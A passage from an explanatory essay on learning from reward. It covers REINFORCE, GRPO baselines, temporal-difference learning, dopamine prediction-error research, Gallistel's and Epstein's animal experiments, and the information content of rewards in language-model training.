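and the right-hand side is the gradient of the expected reward. Williams proved the general result for networks of many units. With one constant learning rate, the average step equals the learning rate times the gradient of expected reward, although the network never estimates that gradient or stores the data it would need to do so. Single steps can still go the wrong way. The proof also assumes that the environment hands out rewards by a rule that stays the same over time.

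### Why rare actions hardly ever gain

If red always gives a reward of 1 and blue always gives 0, a learner that presses red with probability p raises the red score by 1 − p with each red press. The expected change per trial is therefore p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.50 but only 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, at p = 0.01. The expected change is just as small at p = 0.99, but by then the learner has little left to gain.

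A single success at p = 0.01 has a large effect, raising the probability of red to about 0.07. The learner is slow because it presses red only once in a hundred trials on average, and it has no success to learn from until it presses red.

The four-dial lock is a harder case. If each of the 10,000 codes has its own score and all scores start equal, the learner needs 10,000 tries on average to open the lock once. With a learning rate of 1, that success raises the code's probability from 0.0001 to about 0.00027, so the learner would need about 3,700 more tries on average to open the lock again, whereas a person would write the code down after the first success.

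A learning rate of 10 would help, because one success would then raise the probability of the right code to about 0.69. But in the two-button case, the same learning rate would raise the probability of pressing red from 0.50 to over 0.9999 after one reward, even if red is rewarded one time in ten and blue nine times in ten. The learner might never press blue again. A small learning rate limits the effect of a lucky reward, but it also limits how much the learner gains from a success that wasn't luck.

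### Baselines and group comparison

The plain rule also has trouble when every action earns something. If red pays 10 and blue pays 11, each press makes the button just pressed more likely, and a learner that happens to start with a few presses of red may get stuck there. REINFORCE therefore allows a baseline, a number that the learner subtracts from the reward:

change in parameters = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × gradient of log p(action taken)

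Williams suggests using a running average of past rewards as the baseline. With a baseline of 10.5, red's reward becomes −0.5 and blue's becomes +0.5, so pressing red makes the learner less likely to press it again. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average step as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action just taken, because its effects on individual steps average to zero over the learner's choices.

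A baseline changes how much the steps vary, but not their average. In the earlier case, red gives a reward of 1, blue gives 0 and both are equally likely to be pressed. Without a baseline, the gap between the two scores grows by 1 after a press of red and stays the same after a press of blue. With a baseline of 0.5, it grows by 0.5 after either, so the learner also learns from presses that earn no reward. Williams's analysis gave no reason to prefer one baseline to another, though he reports a general belief that comparing rewards in this way improves performance.

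Training a language model with rewards requires a baseline that suits questions of very different difficulty. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the baseline is their mean reward. Each answer's score is its reward minus this mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answers then score about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training makes the words of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change the model. In the usual form of GRPO, every word in an answer gets the same score, however little it contributed, which is a problem of credit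 assignment.

Using the group's mean as the baseline technically breaks Williams's condition, because each answer's reward is included in its own baseline, but in a group of eight this only shortens the average step by an eighth. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. In large groups it replaces the factor p(1 − p) with its square root, so a model that answers correctly one time in a hundred learns about a fifth as fast as one that is right half the time. Without the division, it would learn about a twenty-fifth as fast.

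But if all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, this happens in about 92% of groups. A better baseline helps the model learn more from the correct answers it does generate, but doesn't supply correct answers when there are none.

### Temporal-difference learning

A baseline is a crude prediction of reward. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, keeps a separate prediction for each situation and corrects it along the way, without waiting for the final result. At each step the learner computes a prediction error, δ (delta):

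δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

V is the value, r is the reward just received and γ is the discount from the first section. The error is positive when the reward and the prospects ahead are together better than the learner had predicted. The learner then corrects its prediction by a fraction α (alpha) of the error:

new V(current situation) = old V(current situation) + αδ

On its way to a well, the thirsty animal passes a gate and then a tree. At the well it drinks and receives a reward of 1. All values start at 0, α is 0.5 and, for simplicity, γ is 1. On the first trip, the error is 0 at the gate and the tree, but drinking produces an error of 1, so the value of the well rises to 0.5. On the second trip, walking from the tree to the well produces an error of 0.5, because the well now has a value of 0.5, and the value of the tree rises to 0.25.

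| Values after trip | Gate | Tree | Well | Error on drinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

Value spreads backwards from the water by one situation per trip, and the error on drinking halves each time. After many trips all three values come close to 1, though with γ at 0.9 they would settle at 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The water then no longer surprises the animal, but coming upon the gate unexpectedly does, because a moment earlier the animal had no reason to expect water. If the well is dry, the error there is about −1.

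The learner updates one guess from another, which computer scientists call bootstrapping. Bista lists forgetting this as another practical pitfall. If the value of the tree is wrong, the value of the gate will be wrong too, until more trips correct both.

The two rules work well together. Williams mentions a common arrangement in which a "critic" learns to predict reward while another part of the system chooses actions. The prediction error replaces reward minus baseline, so an action that leads from the gate to the tree immediately becomes more likely, even though its own reward is 0. The agent still receives a single number from outside, but its learned predictions turn that number into feedback at every step. Researchers used temporal-difference learning to train programs that played backgammon and chess at master level.

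A reward must still arrive at least once before any value can spread, so the method does little for the lock.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger already linked with reward and learning, compute something very like δ. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reviews the evidence. In recordings from macaques, between 55% and 80% of dopamine neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or an unexpected cue that predicted reward. Their firing did not change when a fully expected reward came, and it fell when an expected reward failed to come. δ follows the same pattern in the example of the animal at the gate, the well and the dry well.

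Other laboratories have since found the same pattern in several species, using several methods of measurement. Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, a preprint whose authors include Dayan and Montague, measured fast dopamine signals in the lining of the nose in healthy people. Participants received a liquid in one task and played for money in another. In both tasks, the dopamine peak moved from the reward back to the cue over the trials, and in the money game it adapted quickly when the size or timing of the reward changed unexpectedly. The match in timing and size is striking, but it doesn't show that dopamine in the nose causes learning.

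There is also evidence that dopamine neurons in the midbrain cause learning. If an experimenter adds a new cue to one that already predicts a reward perfectly, an animal learns little about the new cue, an effect called blocking. Prediction-error theories explain this easily, because the animal already expects the reward. Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats, and this artificial surprise signal was enough to make the rats learn about the new cue. In other experiments, suppressing the neurons produced the effects of a worse-than-expected result.

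Brains do seem to have a signal much like the temporal-difference error, and animals do seem to learn from it. But findings from the last decade or so mostly count against the ideas that it is the only teaching signal and that it carries only information about reward. Dopamine neurons that project to different regions differ in their activity and in the genes they express, and many do not show the pattern of a temporal-difference error. In 2013 researchers also found that dopamine in one region climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, where the classical theory predicts no error. The theory may still be able to account for this climb, because if value rises steeply enough near the goal, each step brings a small positive error.

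### Many predictions from one reward

The classical theory gives each situation a single value, the average expected reward. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues proposed that the brain instead represents a whole distribution of possible rewards. They took the idea from recent AI research, tested its predictions on recordings of single neurons in the midbrain of mice, and found strong support for it.

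A system can learn a distribution of rewards by using many predictors that weight positive errors (more reward than predicted) and negative errors (less than predicted) in different proportions. Suppose a cue leads to 10 drops of juice half the time and to none otherwise. A predictor that weights both kinds of error equally settles at 5. One that learns three times as fast from positive errors settles at 7.5, because upward and downward steps are equally frequent and, at that value, equal in size, since 3 × (10 − 7.5) = 7.5. One that learns three times as fast from negative errors settles at 2.5. If the cue always led to exactly 5 drops, all three would settle at 5. Together, the predictors can distinguish a gamble from a certain reward, which a single average can't do.

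Similar diversity appears outside the dopamine system. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports that single neurons in the primate anterior cingulate cortex differ in how optimistic their predictions are and in how fast they learn from good and bad surprises.

Distributional coding still relies on a single reward, since the animal gets one amount of juice and all the predictors learn from it. But it drops the idea that a single prediction error goes out unchanged to the whole brain. Other results are harder to reconcile with a single scale of value. Some dopamine neurons also respond when one reward replaces another of a different kind but about the same value, even though a pure value error should then be zero.

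### What came before the reward

Temporal-difference learning stores what is likely to follow a cue. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that the brain instead works backwards from each meaningful event and learns what tends to come before it. In their model, ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning.

Suppose a tone sounds 100 times and food follows 10 times, but food never comes without the tone. The prospective association is weak, at 10%, and the retrospective one is perfect, at 100%. An animal that stores the retrospective figure can still work out what to expect after a tone, using Bayes' rule:

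P(food follows tone) = P(tone preceded food) × P(food) / P(tone)

The calculation here is 100% × 10/100 = 10%. When the food stops, the prospective figure in the animal's memory falls to 0, but the retrospective one stays the same because the animal can only revise it when food arrives.

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues tested this difference in a 2026 preprint, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*. Mice first learned that either of two tones, A and B, led to sugar water half the time. One group then heard A alone, without sugar, until they stopped licking in response to it. The other group also heard A without sugar, but mixed in with trials of B, which still led to sugar half the time. After both groups had also stopped responding to B, the researchers again followed both tones with sugar half the time. The first group relearned the link between A and sugar within a few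 trials, so they had evidently kept the memory. The second group, which had received sugar without A, relearned the link as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never did.

According to the theory, the sugar after B erased the memory of A, and this erasure required dopamine. When the experimenters suppressed dopamine neurons at the moment of the sugar, the mice kept their memory of A. In another group, the rewarded trials of B began only after five daily sessions of A alone, more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to A. These mice also relearned A slowly. Rival models, in which an animal stores the old memory under one hidden context and the new one under another, predict that the memory of A would have been protected from erasure by then.

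*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports that mice needed fewer rewards to learn when the rewards were further apart. Thirsty mice heard a short tone and then received sugar water, about once a minute in one group and once every ten minutes in another. The one-minute mice needed 94 pairings on average before they licked in anticipation, while the ten-minute mice needed 8.8. Both groups therefore took roughly an hour and a half of training, and the one-minute group's extra rewards, about nine in ten of its total, did not speed up learning. The ratio was much the same for gaps of 30 and 300 seconds, with about 176 pairings against 17. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many pairings in the ten-minute group as in the one-minute group.

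A modeller can fit a standard temporal-difference model to either group by choosing a suitable learning rate, α, but the model does not explain why α should grow in proportion to the time between rewards. The modeller can add this as a separate rule, whereas Burke and colleagues derive it from a retrospective model, in which learning happens at each reward. Each mouse in these experiments learned only one tone, so the same proportion may not hold for learning a maze or a language.

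In both studies, reward triggers the learning. The mice seem to keep a record of which events precede rewards and how often rewards come, rather than strengthening a habit by a fixed amount with each reward. Dopamine helps determine when they revise that record.

### A teaching signal without reward

Mice also have a dopamine signal that does not seem to depend on reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right for a reward, depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. They measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, the rear part of a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions. Dopamine there rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and hardly responded to the reward.

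The signal behaved like an action prediction error, the difference between the action a mouse takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. If the habit system gives "left" a probability of 0.6 after a high tone and the mouse goes left, the error is 0.4, but at a probability of 0.95 it is only 0.05. As this account predicts, the signal shrank as the mice learned the task. It was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound, and it grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Making the reward larger or smaller than usual did not significantly change the signal.

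Greenstreet and colleagues then stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as the mice made their choice. Over a session, the mice grew biased towards the choice paired with stimulation, although stimulation didn't make them more likely to choose it on the same trial. Stimulation when the outcome arrived had no effect, and the mice showed no sign of liking or disliking the stimulation. The mice apparently learned from the stimulation to repeat what they had just done in response to the sound, regardless of the outcome.

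This closely resembles Thorndike's law of exercise, which requires repetition but no reward. But in a computer model of the task, a learner with only action prediction errors never improved, because it started by choosing at random and kept repeating its random choices. A learner with only reward prediction errors learned the task, and one with both learned it faster. Results from mice are consistent with this, since switching off cells in the tail of the striatum consistently affected their choices only once they were right more than about 65% of the time.

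Reward is therefore still necessary for this task, and in the model it is sufficient. But if the interpretation is right, the signal claim does not correctly describe how mice learn, because they have a second teaching signal that is not about reward. This agrees with Byrnes's argument from anatomy. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, report that dopamine in rats also tracks errors in predicting neutral cues, during a stage of training without reward.

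Some researchers would drop the prediction error. *The phantastic organ* describes a theory in which dopamine signals how confident an animal is in its current plan. An unexpected reward usually raises that confidence, so in many experiments the two theories predict the same thing. The confidence theory differs in also predicting a dopamine response to information that helps an animal choose but isn't itself rewarding. Dudhabhate and Costa think that the field is probably between paradigms, and that temporal-difference theory will end up either much improved or abandoned.

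### Gallistel's two levers

In *Deconstructing the Law of Effect*, the psychologist C. R. Gallistel asks whether reward changes an animal's policy at all. He suggests that the policy may stay fixed while the animal's information about the world changes. A driver who takes a different road after hearing a traffic report hasn't changed her policy of taking the fastest road.

He and his colleagues tested this with rats in a box with two levers. Holding down a lever could earn a burst of pleasurable brain stimulation through an electrode, which, unlike food, never leaves a rat full. Each lever had its own timer. After the rat collected a reward, the timer waited a random interval before making the next one available, and that reward stayed available until the rat collected it. In such an arrangement, rats, pigeons and people usually match, meaning they divide their time between the options in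 proportion to how much reward they get from each. If two thirds of the rewards come from the left lever, a rat spends about two thirds of its time there.

The law of effect can explain matching through melioration, a gradual process in which the animal keeps shifting towards the option with the higher return, meaning rewards per minute spent on it. Suppose the left lever supplies nine rewards for every one from the right. A rat that divides its time equally gets nine times the return on the left, so it spends more time there. Because the timer limits the rewards available, the extra time earns few additional rewards and the return on the left falls. When the rat spends 90% of its time on the left, the two returns are equal and it stops shifting.

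The experiment used five pairs of schedules, with reward ratios of 9:1, 3:1, 1:1, 1:3 and 1:9. Every pair supplied about 9.4 rewards a minute in total, so the rats could not tell from the overall rate which pair was in effect. During the middle 80 minutes of each two-hour session, one pair replaced another without any signal. Gallistel's group recorded more than 100 such changes. The rats often went from one stable division of their time to a very different one in fewer than five visit cycles (one cycle is one visit to each lever). Sometimes the whole shift seemed to happen within a single cycle.

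Gradual adjustment should take much longer. When 9:1 becomes 1:9, a rat that follows melioration has to move from spending 90% of its time on the left to 10%, and it has to spend time at divisions in between to find out what they return. In the two-button example, the gap between the scores must go from about +2.2 to −2.2, which takes 44 steps of 0.1 even if every step goes the right way. A rat could take bigger steps, but Gallistel points out that the return from a single visit is a very noisy measure, so a rat that relied on it would often move the wrong way, and would keep shifting its time even when nothing had changed. Averaging over many visits would make the rat steadier but slower. A theory therefore has to explain how the real rats stayed steady between changes and still adjusted quickly when one came.

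Gallistel's group also compared the rats with a statistical program that used the same sequence of rewards to calculate the probability that the schedule had changed. The rats usually shifted as soon as that probability became appreciable, and could hardly have shifted sooner.

In his alternative, the rat follows a fixed rule and changes only its estimate of the income from each lever. It leaves a lever at random, at a rate that makes the average length of its visits proportional to the two incomes. It also watches for changes in how fast rewards accumulate. When the evidence for a change is strong enough, it discards everything from before the change and makes a new estimate from the few rewards since. Its behaviour then changes as suddenly as the estimate, with no intermediate policies to try.

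Two other facts support the idea of a fixed rule. First, a rat's chance of leaving a lever stays the same throughout a visit. If results shaped its policy, that chance should rise, because the longer the rat stays, the more likely it is that a reward is waiting at the other lever. Second, people and pigeons keep matching even in experiments where it is the worst available policy. Gallistel thinks evolution built the rule in, since finding a good general policy by trial and error could take more than a lifetime.

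### What a defender can reply

The results count against a learner that keeps two scores and adjusts them in small steps. Williams's proof assumes that rewards follow a fixed rule, but Gallistel's group kept changing the rule. The simplest fix is to raise the learning rate sharply when rewards become surprising. The learner could then shift quickly and behave steadily between shifts, but it would need some way to tell a real change from a run of bad luck, which is most of what Gallistel's change detector does.

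A better reply is to treat the rat's beliefs, such as "the left lever is probably the rich one now", as part of the situation its policy responds to. Over many sessions, a rat could learn from reward to stay mostly on the left when it believes this and mostly on the right when it believes the opposite. After an unsignalled change, the rat updates its belief and changes its behaviour without learning a new policy. The rats in this experiment had experienced frequent changes, so they could have learned such a policy.

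Later work with mice makes this reply more plausible. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* describes a task with two options in which the better one switched at random without a signal. Models in which the mouse updates its beliefs about which option was better by Bayes' rule best fitted both the animals' choices and the dopamine measurements. A reward prediction error can therefore coexist with rapid inference if the brain computes the error from its current beliefs.

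This reply leaves reward learning a role but contradicts the mechanism claim, because the part of the system that works out what has changed does not itself work by strengthening rewarded actions. It also does not explain why rats leave a lever at a constant rate, or why animals keep matching when doing so earns them less reward. The reply would gain support if young rats shifted slowly at the first few changes of their lives and quickly only later, because an inborn rule should work well from the start.

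Gallistel's model also has a gap, because it explains how rats divide their time between two levers they already know how to use, but not how they learn to use them. Wild rats never encounter levers, so evolution can't have given them a policy for holding one down. Rats must learn to do this from experience, which is the kind of change Thorndike proposed his law to explain.

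## Where the behaviour to be rewarded comes from

A rat cannot earn a reward for holding down a lever until it has held one down. It may do that by luck, but in a harder task, such as proving a theorem, the right behaviour may never happen by chance. An explanation of how a learner succeeds at such a task has to include where its attempts come from.

### Generate and test

In *Brainstorms*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argues that all genuine learning depends on some version of the law of effect. He says a theory of intelligence can't rely on something that is already intelligent, such as a little person controlling the brain, because that person's intelligence would then need explaining. Darwin solved the same problem for living things by showing how variation and survival produce well-designed wings without a designer. The law of effect offers a similar solution for behaviour,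 in which an animal's responses vary more or less arbitrarily and reward mechanically makes some of them more likely.

Programmers call the general method generate-and-test. A generator produces candidates, and a tester accepts or rejects them, much as someone doing a crossword thinks of words and checks whether they fit.

To show that learning has to work this way, Dennett treats it as a system's redesign of itself and asks where the information for the new design comes from:

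1. It may come entirely from outside, as when a programmer rewrites a program. In that case the system has not redesigned itself.
2. It may already be present in the old design, as a frog's body plan is in a tadpole. In that case some earlier process did the designing.
3. Otherwise the old design leaves the new one open, and something arbitrary has to settle it, either a random event inside the system or whatever the world happens to send. The result will be better than chance only if the old design can reject some of these arbitrary contributions.

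Dennett counts only the third case, a form of generate-and-test, as genuine learning. He admits the argument is sketchy, and it depends heavily on what counts as a test. Someone who works out the average rainfall for May adds the figures and divides, without trying out candidate averages. A pupil who takes in a teacher's correction falls under the first case, so by Dennett's definition has learned nothing by self-design, though most people would say the pupil has learned.

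Classical conditioning is a harder case because the animal learns without trying anything, as when Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) treats this as a separate kind of learning, without trial and error, and says it is extremely widespread. Even a nematode worm with 302 neurons can do it. On the evidence he reviews, learning from the results of one's own actions appears in fewer groups of animals, though he warns that experimenters often find the two kinds of learning hard to tell apart.

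Dennett could reply that the world supplies the dog with arbitrary pairs of events and that its nervous system keeps only some of them, but this uses the word "test" very loosely. He could also say that natural selection, itself a form of generate-and-test, produced the dog's ability to learn from such pairs. That is probably true, but his claim would then be about the dog's ancestors, and would imply little about what happens in the dog when it learns.

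The argument is most convincing for problems where nobody supplies the answer and the learner has no rule for calculating it, so the learner has to try something that might be wrong. Most problems for which people propose learning by reward are of this kind, because the reward doesn't contain the answer.

### Testing before acting

Learning by trial and error in the world is slow, and it can be fatal. An animal that tests a cliff edge by stepping over it may die before it can learn from the mistake. Dennett calls animals that learn only in this way Skinnerian creatures, after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. He then imagines animals that also have an "inner environment", something in the brain that gives feedback on a possible action before the animal performs it. This "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead", a phrase Dennett borrows from the philosopher Karl Popper, because the animal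 can reject a dangerous action without trying it.

Dennett explains how an inner environment could arise without a designer. Suppose mutations give some Skinnerian creatures various inner environments. Some favour harmful actions, others make no difference, and a few favour useful actions. Animals with the useful kind learn faster and more safely, so they leave more offspring. The inner environment can also change during an animal's life, and the animal then gets better at learning.

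The learned values described in the previous section could serve as a simple inner environment. If the thirsty animal at the gate can anticipate where each path leads, it can compare the value of the tree with the value of what lies the other way and reject the worse path without walking it.

Inner testing can save much of the effort of opening the four-dial lock. A learner who believes that the owner used a day and month can reject all but 366 of the 10,000 codes without trying them. But if the owner used part of a phone number, the same test will probably reject the right code every time. Inner testing works only as well as the test matches the outside world, so the learner must sometimes try candidates that the test would reject, or it will never find the mistake.

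Dennett, following the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, adds that generate-and-test is inefficient unless the generator is selective, producing mostly plausible candidates. He traces that selectivity to earlier rounds of generate-and-test, either in the learner's own past or in its ancestors'. Nobody can therefore tell just by watching a stroke of genius whether the invention happened at that moment or much earlier. Similarly, when an agent solves a problem on its third rewarded attempt, the reward may have selected the solution, but the agent may have succeeded so quickly mainly because its generator already produced good candidates.

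### Selection by small steps

Skinner and, later, the psychologist John Donahoe argued that reward can build complex behaviour by acting repeatedly on small variations, so learning doesn't need a sophisticated way of generating new behaviour. This view, called selectionism, is modelled on evolution, which produced the eye by accumulating many slight improvements.

Animal trainers use this process when they shape behaviour. Epstein (1986), in *Bringing Cognition and Creativity into the Behavioral Laboratory*, gives the example of a rat that learns to press a lever with a force equal to its own weight. No untrained rat presses that hard, but the force of its presses varies. If the trainer rewards only the harder presses, the rat presses harder on average but its presses still vary, so the trainer can raise the requirement again. If the rat starts at about 20 grams and each round adds 3 grams,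 after 94 rounds it reaches 300 grams, a force it might never have produced before training.

Shaping shows that simple selection can produce behaviour far outside an animal's original range, but only if each small change towards the goal earns more reward than no change. The rat's trainer arranged this by raising the requirement gradually. If the trainer had demanded 300 grams from the beginning, the rat would have earned nothing.

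A learner who tries the lock's 10,000 codes in order needs (10,000 + 1)/2, or about 5,000, tries on average. If the lock clicks when each dial is right, the learner can solve the dials one at a time. Each dial then takes between 1 and 10 tries, with an average of 5.5, so the four-dial code takes an average of 4 × 5.5 = 22. With forty dials, the average is 220 tries if each dial clicks and about 5 × 10³⁹ if none does.

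A better generator can help about as much as the clicks do. If the learner knows enough about the owner to guess the right code 5% of the time, it needs 20 tries on average (1/0.05), even though the lock gives no sign of progress.

| Source of help | Average tries |
|---|---|
| None, and codes may repeat | 10,000 |
| The learner avoids repeats | About 5,000 |
| Each dial clicks when it is right | 22 |
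| The learner proposes the right code 5% of the time | 20 |

A selective generator, unlike the clicks, can keep a learner from ever finding the code. A learner who draws only from the 366 dates, with repeats, needs 366 tries on average if the code is a date, but will never open the lock if it isn't. If the learner draws half its tries from the dates and half from all 10,000 codes, it will eventually succeed in either case. It then needs about 700 tries on average if the code is a date and 20,000 if it isn't, which is twice as many as if it had drawn every try from all 10,000 codes.

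Selectionism therefore seems right about tasks that can be learned through a smooth series of small improvements, but not every task seems to be like that. Selectionists can reply that a solution that looks sudden had rewarded precursors that nobody recorded. Dennett complains that behaviourists often assumed such precursors with no evidence except that their theory required them. Testing the reply requires an animal whose relevant history is known.

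### Epstein's pigeons

The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described a chimpanzee that jumped in vain for a hanging banana, paced for several minutes, then suddenly moved a box nearer to the banana, climbed up and tore it down. Köhler took this as evidence of insight, but little was known about what his chimpanzees had done with boxes before. In *'Insight' in the pigeon*, Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984) repeated the test with eleven pigeons. Pigeons do not normally push objects towards targets or climb on them to reach things, so the experimenters could control what experience each bird had.

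The experimenters used food rewards to teach some of the birds two skills in separate sessions. In some sessions, a bird learned to push a small cardboard box towards a green spot, which appeared at random places along the base of the wall. There was no banana in these sessions, and the bird stopped pushing when there was no spot, because pushing then earned nothing. In other sessions, the box was fixed to the floor under a toy banana, and the bird learned to climb onto the box and peck the banana. The experimenters also left each bird alone with the banana out of reach until the bird gave up jumping and flying at it.

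In the test, the banana hung 41 centimetres above the floor, the box stood somewhere else, and there was no green spot. The first three birds all behaved in much the same way, stretching towards the banana and looking back and forth between it and the box. Then each rather suddenly began to push the box towards the banana, correcting its course on the way, stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked. A fourth bird took 24 minutes, but it solved the problem within four minutes once the experimenters had dimmed the bright filming lights.

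The other seven birds had different training:

| Training | Birds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both skills, but no practice in giving up on jumping and flying | 1 | Jumped and flew at the banana for several minutes, then solved the problem after about 7 minutes |
| Pecking the banana, but not climbing | 2 | Failed even with the box directly under the banana |
| Climbing and pecking, but not pushing | 2 | Never pushed the box |
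| Climbing and pecking, plus pushing without a target | 2 | Pushed the box all over the floor; one happened to stop in the right place after more than 14 minutes |

The successful birds had never earned a reward for pushing the box towards the banana, so reward cannot have selected that sequence. But results from the comparison birds suggest that reward had taught the separate behaviours, and that each was needed. Epstein and colleagues explain how these behaviours combined without appealing to insight. At first the banana and the box prompted competing behaviour, which made the bird look puzzled. The bird soon stopped stretching for the banana and pushed the box instead. This brought the box under the banana, the situation in which the bird had learned to climb. They call this last step automatic chaining, because the bird's own action produces the cue for its next one.

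The researchers' account is weakest on why the birds pushed the box towards the banana, which looks nothing like a green spot. Birds that could push the box to the spot but had never learned to peck the banana began pushing the box towards the banana only after Epstein taught them to peck it. The birds may have treated the banana and the spot alike because both had been involved in earning food, a form of generalisation that the researchers said they were still investigating.

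Cook and Fowler (2013), in *'Insight' in pigeons*, repeated the experiment with two birds. One pushed the box around for 20 minutes and failed. Cook and Fowler realised that they had not taught it to stop pushing when the target was absent, and that it had probably learned to push until food came. After six sessions of revised training, it solved the problem in 128 seconds, and every push brought the box closer to the banana. Cook and Fowler made the same changes to the other bird's training before its first test, which it passed in 166 seconds.

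They then tested whether pigeons understand what the box is for. The birds learned to push two boxes, only one of which they could stand on. A bird that understood the problem should have chosen that box, but the birds pushed both about equally. This makes Epstein's explanation more plausible than Köhler's for pigeons, but it doesn't settle what chimpanzees do.

Pigeons can combine more than two skills. Epstein (1987), in *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, put the box behind a door. A bird that had learned separately to open doors, push, climb and peck quickly combined all four. In another experiment, pigeons had learned to match colours to letters on one panel and letters to colours on another. When a bird got access to both panels, it pecked a hidden colour, lit up the matching letter, crossed the chamber, looked back at the letter as a reminder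 of the colour, and chose the right one. The birds stopped pecking the letters when Epstein and Skinner made the task easier, and started again when they made it harder.

In his 1986 chapter, Epstein lists four sources of new behaviour: variation, the combination of existing skills, imitation and instructions. He found that an untrained pigeon would imitate, at a low rate and without reward, another bird that was pecking a ball or pulling a rope for food. He doubts that reward is itself a source of novelty. Reward may stir an animal into activity, and it shifts the range from which the next variations come, but the variation produces the new behaviour.

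The pigeon results make combining skills look easier than it usually is, because the experimenters taught the pigeons the skills the problem required and little else that was relevant. An animal with 20 skills has 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 160,000 possible four-skill sequences, which is a harder search than the lock. Automatic chaining narrows the search, because each action changes the scene and so makes some next actions much more likely than others. But it helps only when every step happens to produce a cue for the right next step.

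### How much information a reward carries

A blind try at the lock is uninformative as well as unlikely to succeed. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If a try succeeds with probability p, its result carries on average

H(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

bits. For a first blind try, p is 0.0001. Success would provide 13.3 bits, which is everything there is to know about the code, but it almost never happens. Failure rules out one code in 10,000 and provides only 0.00014 bits. The average is about 0.0015 bits.

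| Chance of success | Average information in the result |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015 bits |
| 1 in 20 | 0.29 bits |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 bits |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| 99 in 100 | 0.08 bits |

The amount of information in a reward therefore depends on the candidates the learner tries. With the same lock and the same two possible responses, a learner whose candidates succeed half the time gets almost 700 times as much information from each response as one that guesses blindly. A learner that nearly always succeeds also gets little information, because it could have predicted the result.

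These figures are upper limits. If a faulty lock opened at random half the time, whatever code was entered, each result would carry one bit of information, but none about the correct code.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) applies the same limit to language models. If a model writes k answers to a question and receives a reward for each, the rewards carry at most k × H(R) bits of useful information, where H(R) is the average information in one reward. When each answer is marked only right or wrong, that is at most k bits, however long the answers are. In one experiment, a model went through 7,500 maths problems three times, writing four answers to each problem each time. The 90,000 rewards could have carried at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes.

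### Thin supervision

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained that a model may work on a problem for a minute and then receive a single number for the final result. Training spreads that number over everything the model did along the way. Karpathy compared this to sucking supervision through a straw.

Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, makes a similar point about programs that either pass their tests or fail. The result is a single bit, which doesn't show where or why the program went wrong. Zhao describes such a reward as a filter on finished work, and contrasts it with supervised training, in which the model sees the correct continuation at every step. For example, if a worked solution has 300 words, each one of four equally likely choices, it contains 600 bits, while a mark of right or wrong contains at most one.

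But a learner may not need many bits. If it already has 1,000 methods and only one suits the task, about 10 bits are enough to pick it out. Also, most of the 600 bits in the worked solution may concern wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. Morris and colleagues argue that a model trained on worked solutions can't separate the useful features from the rest, so it has to learn both. Reward provides fewer bits but makes the useful features easier to identify, because over many attempts only those features correlate with success.

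They tested this by limiting how much a model could change. They froze all of the roughly 7.6 billion parameters in a version of the language model Qwen2.5 and added 13 adjustable numbers, which take up 26 bytes. These numbers control the strength of fixed, randomly chosen changes throughout the network. The researchers then trained the 13 numbers with GRPO, the group-comparison method from the previous section, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

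The model's score rose from 76% to 91%, and reached 95% with 120 adjustable numbers. Under the same limits, models trained on worked solutions scored 83% and 84%. They needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match the models trained by reward.

The size of the gain on GSM8K is uncertain, because a table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2%, a figure taken from earlier work. From that baseline, training 13 numbers adds less than four points. The average across six sets of maths problems, which include GSM8K and harder problems, doesn't depend on that figure alone. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when the researchers trained 13 numbers, and to 55.2% when they trained every parameter. Training 13 numbers therefore produced about two thirds of the gain from training them all.

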